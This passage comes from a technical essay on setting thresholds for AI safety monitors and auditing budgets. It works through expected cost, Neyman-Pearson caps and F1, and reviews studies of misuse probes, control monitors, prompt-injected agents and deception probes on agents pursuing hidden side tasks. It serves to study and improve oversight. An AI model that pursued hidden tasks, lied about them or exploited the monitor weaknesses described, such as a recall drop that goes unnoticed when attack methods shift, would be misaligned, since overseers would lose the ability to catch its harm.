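Lenin and colleagues chose the guard's thresholds by searching on the test sets themselves. To check for overfitting, they repeated the search on half of each set and scored the other half, and the average F1 fell only to 0.833. But both halves contain the same mix of safe and harmful responses, so this check can't show whether the thresholds suit traffic in which harm is rare. They also publish the FPR and miss rate, which an operator can use to recalculate precision at another prevalence.

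The term "macro F1" has more than one meaning. Lenin and colleagues use it for an average over test sets, but elsewhere it often means the average of two F1 scores, one with harmful items as the positive class and one with harmless items. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that this second version still depends on prevalence. In the running example, a monitor that never flags anything would score 0.5 on it, since its F1 for harmless trajectories is almost 1.

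### When F1 is a reasonable choice

Powers (2015) seems to go too far in arguing, in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, that F1 is based on a mistake and unsuitable in most contexts. Lipton and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes need a single number to compare classifiers, and those researchers may not know how much harm each kind of error will do. If the test set has the same prevalence as deployment, F1 at least counts both kinds of error, and easy true negatives can't inflate it. Piérard and colleagues also prove that rankings by F1 satisfy a set of basic consistency conditions, while rankings by the arithmetic mean of precision and recall do not. They add that F1 is rarely the best compromise between precision and recall. Christen and colleagues recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1, because very different pairs of values can give the same score.

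F1 works better still when every monitor flags the same number of items. Christen and colleagues recommend this because it gives precision and recall the same weights for each classifier. If each monitor flags 500 items from the same traffic, F1 has the same denominator for all of them, so the monitor with the highest F1 is the one that catches the largest number of harmful trajectories. F1 then compares the monitors fairly, but it doesn't choose the threshold, because the audit budget has already set it.

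A user who cares more about recall can use F-beta, the general form of the score:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP).

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and larger values put more weight on misses. Van Rijsbergen described β as how many times more important recall is to the user than precision. With β = 2, the best threshold in the running example at the true prevalence is about 3.57, which gives 21 flags a day and catches 3 harmful trajectories. To use all 500 audits, β would have to be about 14.5. Few people would choose that value based on how much more they value recall. An operator who adjusts β until the flags fill the budget could instead set the threshold directly from the budget.

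## Choosing by expected cost

The expected-cost rule compares what an audit costs with the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose an audit costs c, and auditing a harmful trajectory prevents a loss of L. If a trajectory has probability s of being harmful, auditing it prevents a loss of s × L on average. The audit is therefore worth doing when

s × L ≥ c,  or equivalently  s ≥ c / L.

If a next-morning audit can undo only half the damage, L is half the damage.

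The earlier estimate of $10 per audit covered only ten minutes of an auditor's time. Suppose supervision, delays to users and the loss of privacy bring the cost to $50, and a missed harmful trajectory costs $5,000. The monitor should then flag every trajectory with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. The $50 must include only money or trouble that the company saves by skipping the audit, so auditors' wages don't count if they are salaried and would otherwise sit idle.

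Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general rule with four costs, one for each combination of harmful or harmless and flagged or passed. Flag when

s ≥ A / (A + B),

where A is the extra cost of flagging a harmless item instead of passing it, and B is the extra cost of passing a harmful item instead of flagging it. In the simple case A is c and B is L − c, because the company pays for the audit of a harmful trajectory too, and the formula reduces to c / L. The general version can handle audits that take longer when they find something. If confirming a harmful trajectory takes three hours, as supposed earlier, that audit costs about $900 instead of $50. B falls to $4,100, and the cutoff rises from 1% to 1.2%.

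Elkan warns that people can easily measure the four costs from different starting points. In his example, a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, the cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two costs of refusing should be equal. He recommends measuring gains and losses relative to the situation before the decision.

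The cutoff can also differ from item to item. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full value. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%. A monitor can likewise use a lower cutoff for agents that can do more damage.

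### As a likelihood ratio and as a slope

Most monitors give a suspicion score rather than a probability of harm, so the operator needs the rule in terms of evidence. A probability of c / L means odds of c to L − c. Dividing by the odds before scoring gives the likelihood ratio that a score must reach:

likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − p)/p × c/(L − c).

In the running example this is 9,999 × 50/4,950, or 101. Solving exp(3x − 4.5) = 101 gives a threshold of about 3.04. The monitor then flags about 124 trajectories a day, 4.8 of them harmful. The audits cost $6,200 and prevent losses of about $24,200, so the company is $18,000 a day better off than with no audits.

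When L is much larger than c, the cutoff is roughly the cost of auditing everything divided by the harm expected if nobody audited anything. Auditing all 100,000 trajectories would cost $5 million and ten misses would cost $50,000, so the cutoff is about 100. An operator can therefore choose a threshold from an estimate of total daily harm, without separately estimating the number of incidents and the harm from each. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) likewise calls prevalence and costs interchangeable, since doubling the prevalence has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss.

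The likelihood ratio of a score is the slope of the ROC curve at that score, so the best threshold is where the slope is 101. Lowering the threshold slightly from there, enough to raise the FPR by 0.01 percentage points, adds ten false flags a day and raises recall by about one percentage point, or a tenth of a harmful trajectory a day. The false flags cost $500 and the extra recall is worth $495, so the company gains nothing by going further. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, draw this as parallel lines with that slope. All points on one line have the same expected cost, and the best operating point is where the curve touches the highest line it reaches.

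The convex hull is the tightest outward-bulging boundary around a monitor's operating points. Provost and Fawcett show that when a monitor has just a few points, only the hull's corners can have the lowest expected cost, so a threshold whose point lies below the hull is never the best choice, whatever the costs.

Some monitors do output a probability, but it usually reflects the prevalence of harm in their training data. Elkan proves a formula for converting it to a different prevalence, assuming that harmful and harmless items each look the same as they did in training. A likelihood ratio of 101 corresponds to a 99% probability of harm on a balanced test set but 1% in deployment. An operator who applied the 1% cutoff to the unconverted probabilities would flag about half of all harmless trajectories.

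The conversion doesn't help if the probabilities are wrong. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, show this with a simple classifier for sonar signals. They set its threshold at the value the theory recommends, and over a wide range of costs it did worse than giving every item the same label. Ling and Sheng describe a safer method, which is to try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest cost. This method requires only that harmful items tend to score higher than harmless ones.

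### When the audit budget binds

If each miss loses $5,000, the company uses 124 of its 500 audits. The budget is slack, meaning it doesn't affect the choice of threshold. Using the other 376 audits would cost $18,800 and prevent only about $8,900 of losses.

Now suppose a miss costs $500,000. The cutoff falls to a probability of 0.01%, which equals the prevalence, so the required likelihood ratio is 1 and the threshold is 1.5. The monitor would flag about 6,700 trajectories a day, over 13 times as many as the auditors can examine. The budget now binds, and the company has to solve a constrained problem:

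maximize  L × TP − c × flags,  with  flags ≤ 500.

The standard method is to charge an extra price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each flag and raise it until the number of flags fits the budget. Flagging a trajectory is then worthwhile when

s × L ≥ c + λ.

If the budget is slack, λ is zero. If it binds, λ is the shadow price of an audit, the net benefit of one more audit. In the example, flagging 500 trajectories requires a threshold of 2.58. A trajectory at that threshold has a 0.255% chance of being harmful. Auditing one more such trajectory would prevent $1,275 of losses on average and cost $50, so the shadow price is about $1,200.

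An auditor who does 36 audits a day would therefore add about $44,000 a day in net benefit, far more than an auditor earns. The benefit shrinks as the team grows, because each new auditor examines trajectories that are less suspicious. The shadow price falls to about $550 with 1,000 audits a day and $210 with 2,000, and reaches zero at about 6,700.

When the loss per miss is above about $19,600, the audit budget fixes the threshold at 2.58, whatever the exact loss. An operator who is sure that a miss costs at least $20,000 therefore doesn't need a more precise estimate to set the threshold, though the exact figure still matters for deciding how many auditors to hire.

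If several kinds of activity share one team of auditors, they should share one shadow price. At a total price of $1,275 per audit, a trajectory that could cause a $500,000 loss is worth auditing if it has at least a 0.255% chance of being harmful, while one that could cause a $50,000 loss needs at least a 2.55% chance. Giving each kind of activity its own fixed quota would usually waste audits, because moving an audit from a quota with a lower shadow price to one with a higher shadow price would prevent more harm.

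Provost and Fawcett also consider a team that can handle a fixed number of cases. When a monitor's scores are too coarse for a single threshold to match that number, they combine two thresholds at random. For example, suppose auditors can examine 500 trajectories, and 300 score 8 or more while another 600 score 7. The auditors examine all of the first group and a random third of the second.

The company could also spend money on a better monitor. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* compares improving predictions with expanding access in programmes with limited places, where expanding access can do more good. In the running example, widening the gap between the two means from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations would raise the daily catch from 6.6 to 8.2 with the same 500 audits. Catching that many with the old monitor would take nearly 1,900 audits and cost about $69,000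 more a day, so the better monitor is worth buying if it costs less than that.

### The weights behind the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind used weighted errors to set thresholds in research that informed its misuse monitoring of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's internal activations as input. The model computes these anyway, so running a probe adds very little compute. A flag can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal answer, so a false positive may deny a user an answer as well as take up an auditor's time.

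The researchers collected three kinds of prompt: ordinary harmless traffic, attacks, and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. An example is a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They gave a weight of 50 to the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate on attacks and 2 to the FPR on hard negatives. Since the data for choosing thresholds contained no hard negatives, each probe's threshold was in effect the one that minimized

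50 × FPR on ordinary traffic + 5 × miss rate on attacks.

The weight of 2 affected only the overall score for comparing classifiers on test data.

These weights seem to treat a false positive as ten times worse than a miss. But they apply to rates, and one percentage point of FPR covers far more prompts than one percentage point of the miss rate. To convert them into costs per error, divide each weight by that group's share of traffic. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000,

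cost of a miss / cost of a false positive = (5 / 0.0001) / (50 / 0.9999) ≈ 1,000.

At a prevalence of 1 in 100, a miss would count as much as about ten false positives, and at 1 in 11, a miss and a false positive would count equally. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by rarity, writing that "true negatives are very rare", by which they presumably mean attacks.

The same conversion applies to the weight of 2. If a false positive is equally bad on a security question and on an ordinary prompt, weights of 50 and 2 are right when ordinary prompts are 25 times as common as security questions. If security questions are rarer than that, the weights penalize each false positive on them more heavily than one on ordinary traffic. The researchers say the opposite, that occasional false positives on security questions are acceptable.

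In the running example, a 10-to-1 ratio means a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 10 and a threshold of 2.27. The monitor would flag about 1,200 trajectories a day, more than twice the audit budget.

The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. An appendix gives results for the earlier weights. The table compares the two settings for the probe design the researchers selected for further experiments.

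| Error on test data | Miss weight 5 | Miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False positives, short security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| False positives, harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Misses, attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten by a language model | 42.5% | 69.6% |

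With the higher weight, the miss rate on short attacks is 8.1 points lower and the false positive rate on ordinary prompts is about 0.5 points higher. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that is about 600 extra false positives for each extra attack caught. A miss counts as much as about 200 false positives under the earlier weights and about 1,000 under the later ones, so the trade is worth making only under the later weights.

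The weights also affect which classifier looks best. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor by asking it for a verdict on each prompt, so it had no threshold to adjust. It made the same errors whether misses had a weight of 5 or 1, but it had the lowest weighted error of 16 classifiers at a weight of 5 and came eighth of 15 at a weight of 1.

A different formula can change the threshold even when the weights stay the same. Early in the project, the researchers searched for probe designs with a program called AlphaEvolve, which minimized the largest of several weighted error rates instead of their sum. False positives in ordinary traffic had a weight of 200 and misses had a weight of 4. Minimizing the larger of these two terms makes them equal, so the miss rate ends up 50 times the FPR. In the running example, that gives a threshold of 2.50, while minimizing the sum with the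 same weights gives 2.80. Only the sum corresponds to expected cost. The researchers also tried hard limits on FPRs, but found the jumps in the score too confusing.

### When prevalence and loss are guesses

The expected-cost rule is hard to apply because operators rarely know its inputs. Feng and colleagues say that in most applications the costs are unknown and experts can't easily provide them, and that assigning them is sometimes "difficult or immoral." A missed harmful trajectory might cause anything from a deleted file to a data leak, and the operator has to guess how common each is.

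The usual reply is that any threshold implies values for these quantities, even if the operator hasn't written them down. Assuming an audit costs $50, the table shows the loss per miss that would make each threshold the best choice.

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Implied loss, 10 harmful a day | Implied loss, 1 harmful a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | FPR of 10% | $960,000 | $9.6 million |
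| 2.33 | FPR of 1% | $42,000 | $420,000 |
| 2.58 | fills the audit budget | $19,600 | $196,000 |
| 3.09 | FPR of 0.1% | $4,300 | $42,000 |
| 3.87 | best F1 at true prevalence | $460 | $4,100 |

Defaults that seem neutral also imply a value for each miss. Feng and colleagues mention that when costs are unknown, people often weight errors on the rare class more heavily in proportion to its rarity. In the running example, a miss would then count as much as 9,999 false flags. This gives the same threshold as a $500,000 loss per miss, and about 6,700 flags a day.

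The reply seems right, within limits. An operator who finds $460 per miss absurdly low has learned something useful about the F1 threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a cap on false positives also amounts to a likelihood-ratio cutoff, so choosing a cap doesn't avoid the trade-off. But the table doesn't show what a miss actually costs, and its last two columns differ by a factor of about ten because a threshold implies only a combination of prevalence and loss. A threshold also doesn't always reflect what the operator believes. A company that flags 500 trajectories because it has only 14 auditors may think a miss costs $19,600 or $19 million.

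How much a bad guess matters depends largely on whether the audit budget limits the choice of threshold. In the running example, making harm ten times rarer raises the unconstrained threshold by ln(10)/3, or about 0.77. The table shows this for both losses, along with the threshold the company would use with 500 audits.

| Harmful per day | Loss per miss | Best threshold without a budget | Flags without a budget | Threshold with 500 audits | Shadow price |
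|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 3.81 | 7 | 3.81 | $0 |
| 10 | $5,000 | 3.04 | 124 | 3.04 | $0 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 2.27 | 1,230 | 2.62 | $90 |
| 1 | $500,000 | 2.27 | 1,170 | 2.58 | $80 |
| 10 | $500,000 | 1.50 | 6,700 | 2.58 | $1,200 |
| 100 | $500,000 | 0.73 | 23,300 | 2.62 | $14,100 |

With a loss of $5,000, the company does 7 audits if there is one harmful trajectory a day and 124 if there are ten. With a loss of $500,000, it does 500 audits in either case and the threshold barely changes. The shadow price changes by a factor of about 16, so uncertainty about the number of harmful trajectories affects how many auditors to hire much more than where to set the threshold.

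When the audit budget is slack, a wrong guess about the number of harmful trajectories is expensive. Suppose the loss is $5,000 and the operator expects ten harmful trajectories a day but there is only one. At a threshold of 3.04, the audits cost about $3,500 a day more than they save. At the threshold chosen for one a day, they would save about $700 more than they cost. If the operator instead expects one when there are ten, the company forgoes about $8,000 a day. Guessing too low is more expensive here, which is a reason to lean towards a lower threshold.

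An operator who can't decide between two estimates of prevalence can use their average, because expected cost rises linearly with prevalence. If one and ten harmful trajectories a day seem equally likely, the average is 5.5 and the best threshold is 3.24, which is closer to the best threshold for ten a day than to the best threshold for one. Uncertain losses can be averaged too, but a few extreme cases may then dominate the average. A 1% chance that a miss costs $50 million adds $500,000 to the average loss, enough to make the audit budget the limiting factor whatever a miss costs in the other 99% of cases. For monitors meant to prevent disasters, the threshold may depend almost entirely on a guess about the worst cases.

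### Showing a range of costs

An operator can plot how each threshold performs over a range of estimates instead of settling on one. Provost and Fawcett do this on the ROC curve. In their example, harmless cases are five times as common as harmful ones, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The best threshold is then where the curve's slope is between 0.2 and 0.5. The same classifier is best throughout that range, so more precise estimates would only fine-tune its threshold.

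Slopes are hard to judge by eye, so Drummond and Holte plot cost directly. The horizontal axis of their cost curve combines prevalence and costs into one number between 0 and 1:

x = p × cost of a miss / (p × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × cost of a false flag).

The vertical axis is expected cost, as a share of what it would be if the classifier got every item wrong:

y = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × FPR.

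Each threshold is a straight line from its FPR on the left to its miss rate on the right. The lowest line at any point shows the best threshold for that combination of prevalence and costs. Flagging nothing is the diagonal from 0 to 1, and flagging everything is the diagonal from 1 to 0. A threshold is useful only where its line is below both diagonals.

In the running example, the cost of a miss in this formula is L − c, because catching a harmful trajectory still requires paying for an audit. A loss of $5,000 puts x at about 1%, and a loss of $500,000 puts it at 50%. The line for a threshold of 2.58 is below both diagonals when x is between 0.7% and 75%, which corresponds to losses between about $3,800 and $1.5 million. If the loss is less than about $3,800, the company would do better to audit nothing than to use this threshold.

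Cost curves are less convenient when the audit budget limits how many flags the monitor can raise. Drummond and Holte recommend the ROC curve in this case, because the limit is a straight line on the ROC plot and the best operating point is where that line crosses the curve.

Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an exchange rate:

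net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × s\*/(1 − s\*).

Here n is the number of items and s\* is the probability at which the decision-maker is indifferent between acting and not acting. In the audit problem, s\* is c / L. Plotting net benefit against s\* gives a decision curve. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference", and recommend a model if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences.

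Sensible values of s\* are much lower for AI monitoring than for cancer diagnosis. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* concentrates on values from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals at 5% and 2.3 at 30%. If an audit costs $50, a loss of $5,000 per miss gives an s\* of 1%, and a loss of $500,000 gives 0.01%. An operator who copied the medical range would leave out any loss above $1,000 per miss.

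The next table gives the net benefit of three thresholds in the running example, multiplied by the 100,000 daily trajectories. Each value is the number of harmful trajectories caught per day, minus a penalty for false flags.

| Loss per miss | s\* | Threshold 3.87 | Threshold 3.04 | Threshold 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 1.6 | −1.4 | −19.3 |
| $5,000 | 1% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| $20,000 | 0.25% | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
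| $500,000 | 0.01% | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

No threshold is best in every row, but a rough estimate of what a miss costs is enough to choose between two of them. A threshold of 2.58 has a lower expected cost than 3.04 if a miss costs more than about $10,600, and 3.04 has a lower expected cost than 3.87 if a miss costs more than about $2,000. An operator whose estimates run from $20,000 to $500,000 can therefore choose 2.58 without narrowing them.

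Net benefit can mislead if it counts flags that nobody has time to examine. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers propose calculating the net benefit achievable with limited resources. With a $500,000 loss, a threshold of 1.5 has a net benefit of 8.7 if auditors examine all 6,700 flags. If they examined a random 500, the net benefit would be about 0.65. Examining the 500 highest-scoring flags would achieve 6.6, the same as a threshold of 2.58.

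## Choosing by a cap on false positives

An operator who can't estimate what a missed harmful trajectory costs may still know how many false flags the auditors can handle. The Neyman-Pearson rule starts from that limit. The operator caps the FPR at some value α and then seeks the highest recall within the cap:

maximize recall, with FPR ≤ α.

In the running example, nearly all flags are false, so 500 audits a day allow an FPR of about 0.5%. The threshold is then 2.58 and recall is 66%. A higher threshold would leave some audits unused, and a lower one would push the FPR above the cap.

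A threshold is only one way to decide what to flag. The monitor could also flag a middle band of scores, or some items at random. The Neyman-Pearson problem covers all such rules, and in 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which is best.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The best rule flags items in order of their likelihood ratio, starting with the highest, until the FPR reaches the cap. Flagging any kind of item raises both recall and the FPR. The likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit of FPR, so flagging the items with the highest ratios first gives the most recall within the cap.

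Suppose a monitor gives only four scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | Share of harmless items | Share of harmful items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 30% | 10 |
| 3 | 1% | 45% | 45 |
| 2 | 6% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |

If the cap is 3%, the rule first flags every item that scores 3. This uses one percentage point of FPR and catches 45% of harmful items. Items that score 4 have the next-highest ratio, but flagging all of them would use three points and only two are left. The rule therefore flags a random two thirds of them, which raises recall from 45% to 65%.

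To prove that no other rule does better, let k be the likelihood ratio at which the allowance runs out (10 in this example). The ratio rule flags every item with a ratio above k, passes every item with a ratio below k, and flags items with a ratio of exactly k with whatever probability brings the FPR to α. Compare it with any other rule whose FPR is at most α. For each possible piece of evidence x, write f₁(x) for its probability among harmful items, f₀(x) for its probability among harmless ones, and d(x) for the ratio rule's chance of flagging x minus the other rule's chance. Then

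d(x) × (f₁(x) − k × f₀(x)) ≥ 0 for every x.

If the ratio is above k, the bracket is positive, and d(x) can't be negative because the ratio rule always flags such items. If the ratio is below k, the bracket is negative, and d(x) can't be positive because the ratio rule never flags them. If the ratio equals k, the bracket is zero. Now add up the left-hand side over all x. The f₁ terms sum to the difference in recall and the f₀ terms to the difference in FPR, so

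recall of ratio rule − recall of other rule ≥ k × (α − FPR of other rule).

The right-hand side is at least zero, because the other rule's FPR is at most α. The other rule therefore can't have a higher recall.

The cutoff k is also the rate at which recall rises as the cap loosens. In the running example, k is about 25 at an FPR of 0.5%, so raising the cap by 0.1 percentage points adds a little over two percentage points of recall.

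Randomisation matters only when many items share the same ratio. This never happens with the running example's continuous scores, but it is common with real scores. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (2026) uses monitors that score programs with whole numbers from 0 to 100, and many harmless programs tie at the threshold. It flags tied programs with the probability that makes the FPR equal its target. An operator who dislikes treating identical scores differently can leave all tied items unflagged, which would reduce recall from 65% to 45% in the four-score example.

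### Reading recall off a given score

Recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) is a simpler measure. The evaluator finds the threshold on the monitor's score that gives the chosen FPR and reports the recall there, which is one point on the ROC curve. This is the best possible recall at that FPR only if the score rises with the likelihood ratio.

In the four-score example, a score of 4 is weaker evidence than a score of 3. This could happen if the monitor gave its top score to anything that mentions passwords, including many harmless security tasks. With a threshold of 4, the FPR is 3% and recall is 30%, less than half the ratio rule's recall at the same FPR.

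The ROC curve can reveal such a problem, because its slope is the likelihood ratio. If the score rises with the ratio, the curve gets steadily flatter from left to right. Here the slope is 10 up to an FPR of 3% and then 45 up to 4%, so the curve has a dent. Mixing two thresholds at random, as Provost and Fawcett suggest, recovers some of the lost recall. Flagging a random three quarters of all items that score 3 or more gives an FPR of 3% and a recall of 56%. To reach 65% at the same FPR, the operator has to reorder the scores, which requires enough labelled items to estimate the ratio at each score.

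In the running example, the likelihood ratio is exp(3x − 4.5), which rises with the score x. A threshold of 2.58 is therefore the Neyman-Pearson rule for a 0.5% cap on false positives, and no other use of this score can catch more than 66% within the cap. If the operator also knows which agents had access to customer data, a ratio calculated from both the score and the access may separate the groups better.

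### When a cap and a cost agree

The expected-cost rule is also a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, so it and a cap can pick the same threshold. They do so when the cost rule's cutoff equals the slope of the ROC curve at the capped FPR:

(1 − p)/p × c/(L − c) = k.

If there are ten harmful trajectories a day and each audit costs $50, a 0.5% cap on false positives gives the same threshold as assigning a loss of about $19,900 to each miss.

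Feng and colleagues compare the rules as cutoffs on the probability of harm. The rule that makes the fewest errors flags items with a probability above one half, and the rule that minimizes expected cost sets its cutoff from the ratio of costs. The Neyman-Pearson cutoff depends on how the scores are distributed, so nobody can state it in advance. In the running example, the rule that makes the fewest errors has a score threshold of 4.57 and flags less than one trajectory a day.

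To set a cap, the operator needs a value for α and a sample of scores from harmless traffic, which is easy to collect because almost all traffic is harmless. The cost rule instead requires the prevalence and the loss per miss. Gao describes both as possible objectives for an alarm and uses the cap, because the experiments didn't measure the losses from mistaken reviews or blocks.

Changes in prevalence also affect the two rules differently. The table assumes a loss of $19,900 per miss for the cost rule and no limit on audits.

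| Harmful per day | Threshold with 0.5% cap | Flags with cap | Threshold by cost | Flags by cost | Loss per miss at which the cap is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 501 | 3.34 | 42 | $198,000 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 507 | 2.58 | 507 | $19,900 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 566 | 1.81 | 3,600 | $2,000 |

With a cap, the threshold and the number of false flags stay the same when prevalence changes, which suits a team of fixed size. The drawback is that the operator may audit too much or too little. If only one trajectory a day is harmful, auditing the capped monitor's flags costs about $25,000 a day and prevents about $13,000 of losses. If 100 are harmful, thousands more audits would be worth paying for. An operator who uses a cap should therefore reconsider it when the estimate of prevalence changes, even though the formula doesn't require this.

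### One cap over mixed traffic

Gao points out that a cap on the overall FPR doesn't limit the FPR for each kind of task. Suppose 5% of the harmless traffic in the running example comes from security teams, and their harmless work scores one point higher on average. To keep the overall FPR at 0.5%, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 2.74. The monitor then flags 4.1% of the security teams' harmless work, about 13 times the rate for ordinary harmless work (0.3%).

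An operator could instead require that no group's FPR exceed the cap. A single threshold would have to be 3.58 to bring the security teams' FPR down to 0.5%, and this would cut recall from 60% to 28%. Separate thresholds for the two groups avoid most of this loss, but setting each one requires enough harmless examples from that group. Gao reports FPRs by group but doesn't promise to control them, because several groups in the test data had too few examples.

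### Which error to cap

Statisticians who work on Neyman-Pearson classification usually cap the more serious error. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) call whichever error has priority the "type I error" and cap it. In their cancer diagnosis example, that error is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. Feng and colleagues also cap the error on the rare class. Monitor researchers who followed this practice would cap the miss rate and then minimize false flags.

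Most operators cap false positives rather than misses because audits are scarce, even though a missed data leak is far worse than ten minutes wasted on a false alarm. Flagging more items does little good if nobody has time to examine them. A cap on the miss rate is also harder to enforce, because an operator may have only a few dozen real harmful examples to estimate it from, or none.

The lemma works the same way with the two errors swapped, and both versions give points on the same ROC curve. In the running example, capping the miss rate at 34% gives the same threshold as capping the FPR at 0.5%. The choice of cap matters when conditions change. Suppose attackers adopt a new method and harmful trajectories now score 2 on average instead of 3. With the FPR capped at 0.5%, recall falls from 66% to 28%, but the total number of flags falls only from 507 to 503, so someone watching the workload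 would see nothing wrong. With the miss rate capped at 34%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 1.58 and find people to examine 5,800 flags a day, so the problem would be hard to overlook. But the miss rate can be measured only on harmful items, so the operator would first have to know about the new method and have examples of it.

Capping the miss rate is the same as setting a floor for recall. An operator can choose the floor and report how many audits it requires, so choosing a threshold becomes a decision about how many auditors to employ. The table applies this to the running example, with each auditor doing 36 audits a day.

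| Recall floor | Threshold | Flags per day | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 140 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.16 | 1,550 | 43 |
| 90% | 1.72 | 4,300 | 120 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 8,800 | 240 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 25,000 | 700 |

Raising the recall floor from 90% to 95% adds about 4,500 audits a day and catches one more harmful trajectory every two days. Managers may find this tradeoff easier to judge than an FPR. The value of a better monitor is also clearer when measured by audit load. If the gap between the two means widened from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations, recall at an FPR of 0.5% would rise from 66% to 82%. At a recall floor of 90%, the same improvement would cut the load from 4,300 flags a day to about 1,340.

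A floor on the detection rate makes most sense where a single miss could be disastrous and the operator can add reviewers to meet the floor. With a fixed team, it is better to set the threshold by the false positive rate and also publish the audit loads that several floors would require, so that the people who decide the team's size can see how much detection they are giving up.

### Flags that must also be timely

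Researchers choose their caps based partly on the false positive rates their monitors can achieve. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations by recall at an FPR of at most 10%, a cap most of them could meet. With the study's main monitoring model, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold at a 2% cap, because too many harmless trajectories received the top score. In the running example, a 10% cap would allow up to 10,000 false flags a day, 20 times the audit budget.

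The study also measured whether the flag came at the right moment. For each harmful trajectory, the researchers marked a window from when the agent first committed to a harmful action until it carried out the overall goal. The median window was 10 messages long when the user had split up a harmful request and 2 when a tool's output contained planted instructions. A detection counted only if the monitor's first flag fell inside the window, and the cap on flagged harmless trajectories stayed the same. The table gives the results for four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4.

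| What the monitor judges | Recall, split-up requests | Timely flags, split-up requests | Recall, planted instructions | Timely flags, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, seen alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Conversation as a whole | 96% | 17% | no threshold | no threshold |
| Current action, with the conversation as context | 94% | 43% | over 99% | 95% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% | over 99% | 90% |

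The monitor with the highest recall on split-up requests has the lowest share of timely flags. Most of its first flags come too early, often on the user's message just before the agent acts. When the researchers counted only scores given to the agent's messages, the share rose from 17% to 41%. Counting flags up to four messages early as timely raised the share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked.

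Timeliness also changes how to choose the best threshold. Lowering a threshold can never reduce recall, so the ordinary Neyman-Pearson rule always uses the full false-positive allowance. But a lower threshold can move a trajectory's first flag from inside the window to before it. The threshold with the most timely flags may therefore have an FPR well below the cap. Pramod and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each measure, so the two percentages for a monitor may come from different thresholds.

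How much an early flag matters depends on how the flag is used. If an auditor reads the whole trajectory afterwards, they will see the harm wherever the flag fell, so ordinary recall is the better guide. If the flag stops the agent, an early one interrupts work that may still be harmless. Even then, the timely share probably understates the monitors' value. The monitors the researchers examined flagged at most 3% of harmful trajectories late, so nearly all the flags came before the harm was complete. The researchers also inspected 21 early flags and found only one where the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful.

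### A cap of 1% on steps

A stricter cap can show differences between monitors that don't appear in the AUC. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model believes to be false. They tested the probes on agents doing office and computing tasks. In one test, each agent worked through 14 scenarios 50 times, and in half of the runs it was also told to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score after the answer "No" with its score after "Yes".

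A language model labelled the first step of each side task, and steps from that point on counted as harmful. Recall was the share of harmful steps that the probe flagged, and the FPR was the share of all other steps that it flagged. The highest AUC was 0.987 for a probe and 0.977 for a language model that read the agent's actions. At an FPR of 1%, the difference in recall could be much larger. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe's recall was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. With Kimi K3 as the agent, however, a monitor based on GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest recall.

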